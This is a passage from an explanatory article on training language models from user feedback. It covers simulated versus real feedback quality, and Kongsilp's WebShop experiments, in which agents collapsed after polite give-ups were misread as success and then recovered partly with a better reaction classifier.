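- parts that give no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as a request for an unrelated poem

The model learns the requirements as part of its normal behaviour and ignores the third group. A second component learns when an optional preference applies and whether the answer already satisfies it. This prevents the model from using kitchen analogies in every explanation after one user asks for one. When the researchers trained requirements and preferences together as normal behaviour, one model's AlpacaEval score fell from 66.4% to 64.6%.

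Li and colleagues also compared simulated users with real ones. They used a language model to check whether the first piece of feedback in each task was relevant, explained the problem, and was specific enough to act on. Feedback met all three conditions in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% with real users. The gap hardly changed when the researchers matched the kinds of task. Their method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 with simulated feedback. Another model's win rate against the original answers rose by only about one percentage point with real feedback.

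Politeness causes a more serious misreading. In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, an agent tried 30 tasks a day on WebShop and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to like. When the training used the true outcomes, the agent's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then simulated users who reacted more like people and had a separate model interpret their reactions. Of the five agents trained this way, two scored 55 and 57 after two weeks, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night.

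Each of those three agents had learned from one to three failed attempts that ended with the user warmly thanking the agent for trying and leaving. The agent had bought nothing in these attempts, so it learned not to buy. The program made this worse by counting each step as a separate training example. A failed attempt ran to the limit of 15 steps, while a good purchase took about three, so one failure could outweigh several successes. Kongsilp then counted each attempt once and made the agent wait for five new examples before training, but two of the five agents still collapsed.

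A better classifier of user reactions helped more. It first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether that verdict was good or bad. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% before. However, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Kongsilp designed the simulated users and added an example very close to the earlier failures to the new classifier's instructions, so the improvement would probably be smaller with real people.

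With this reader, four of the five agents scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by agents trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from one example of politely giving up. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, while the agents trained on true outcomes still scored about 62. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few examples rather than incorrect ones, since nearly all the examples these agents learned from were correct.
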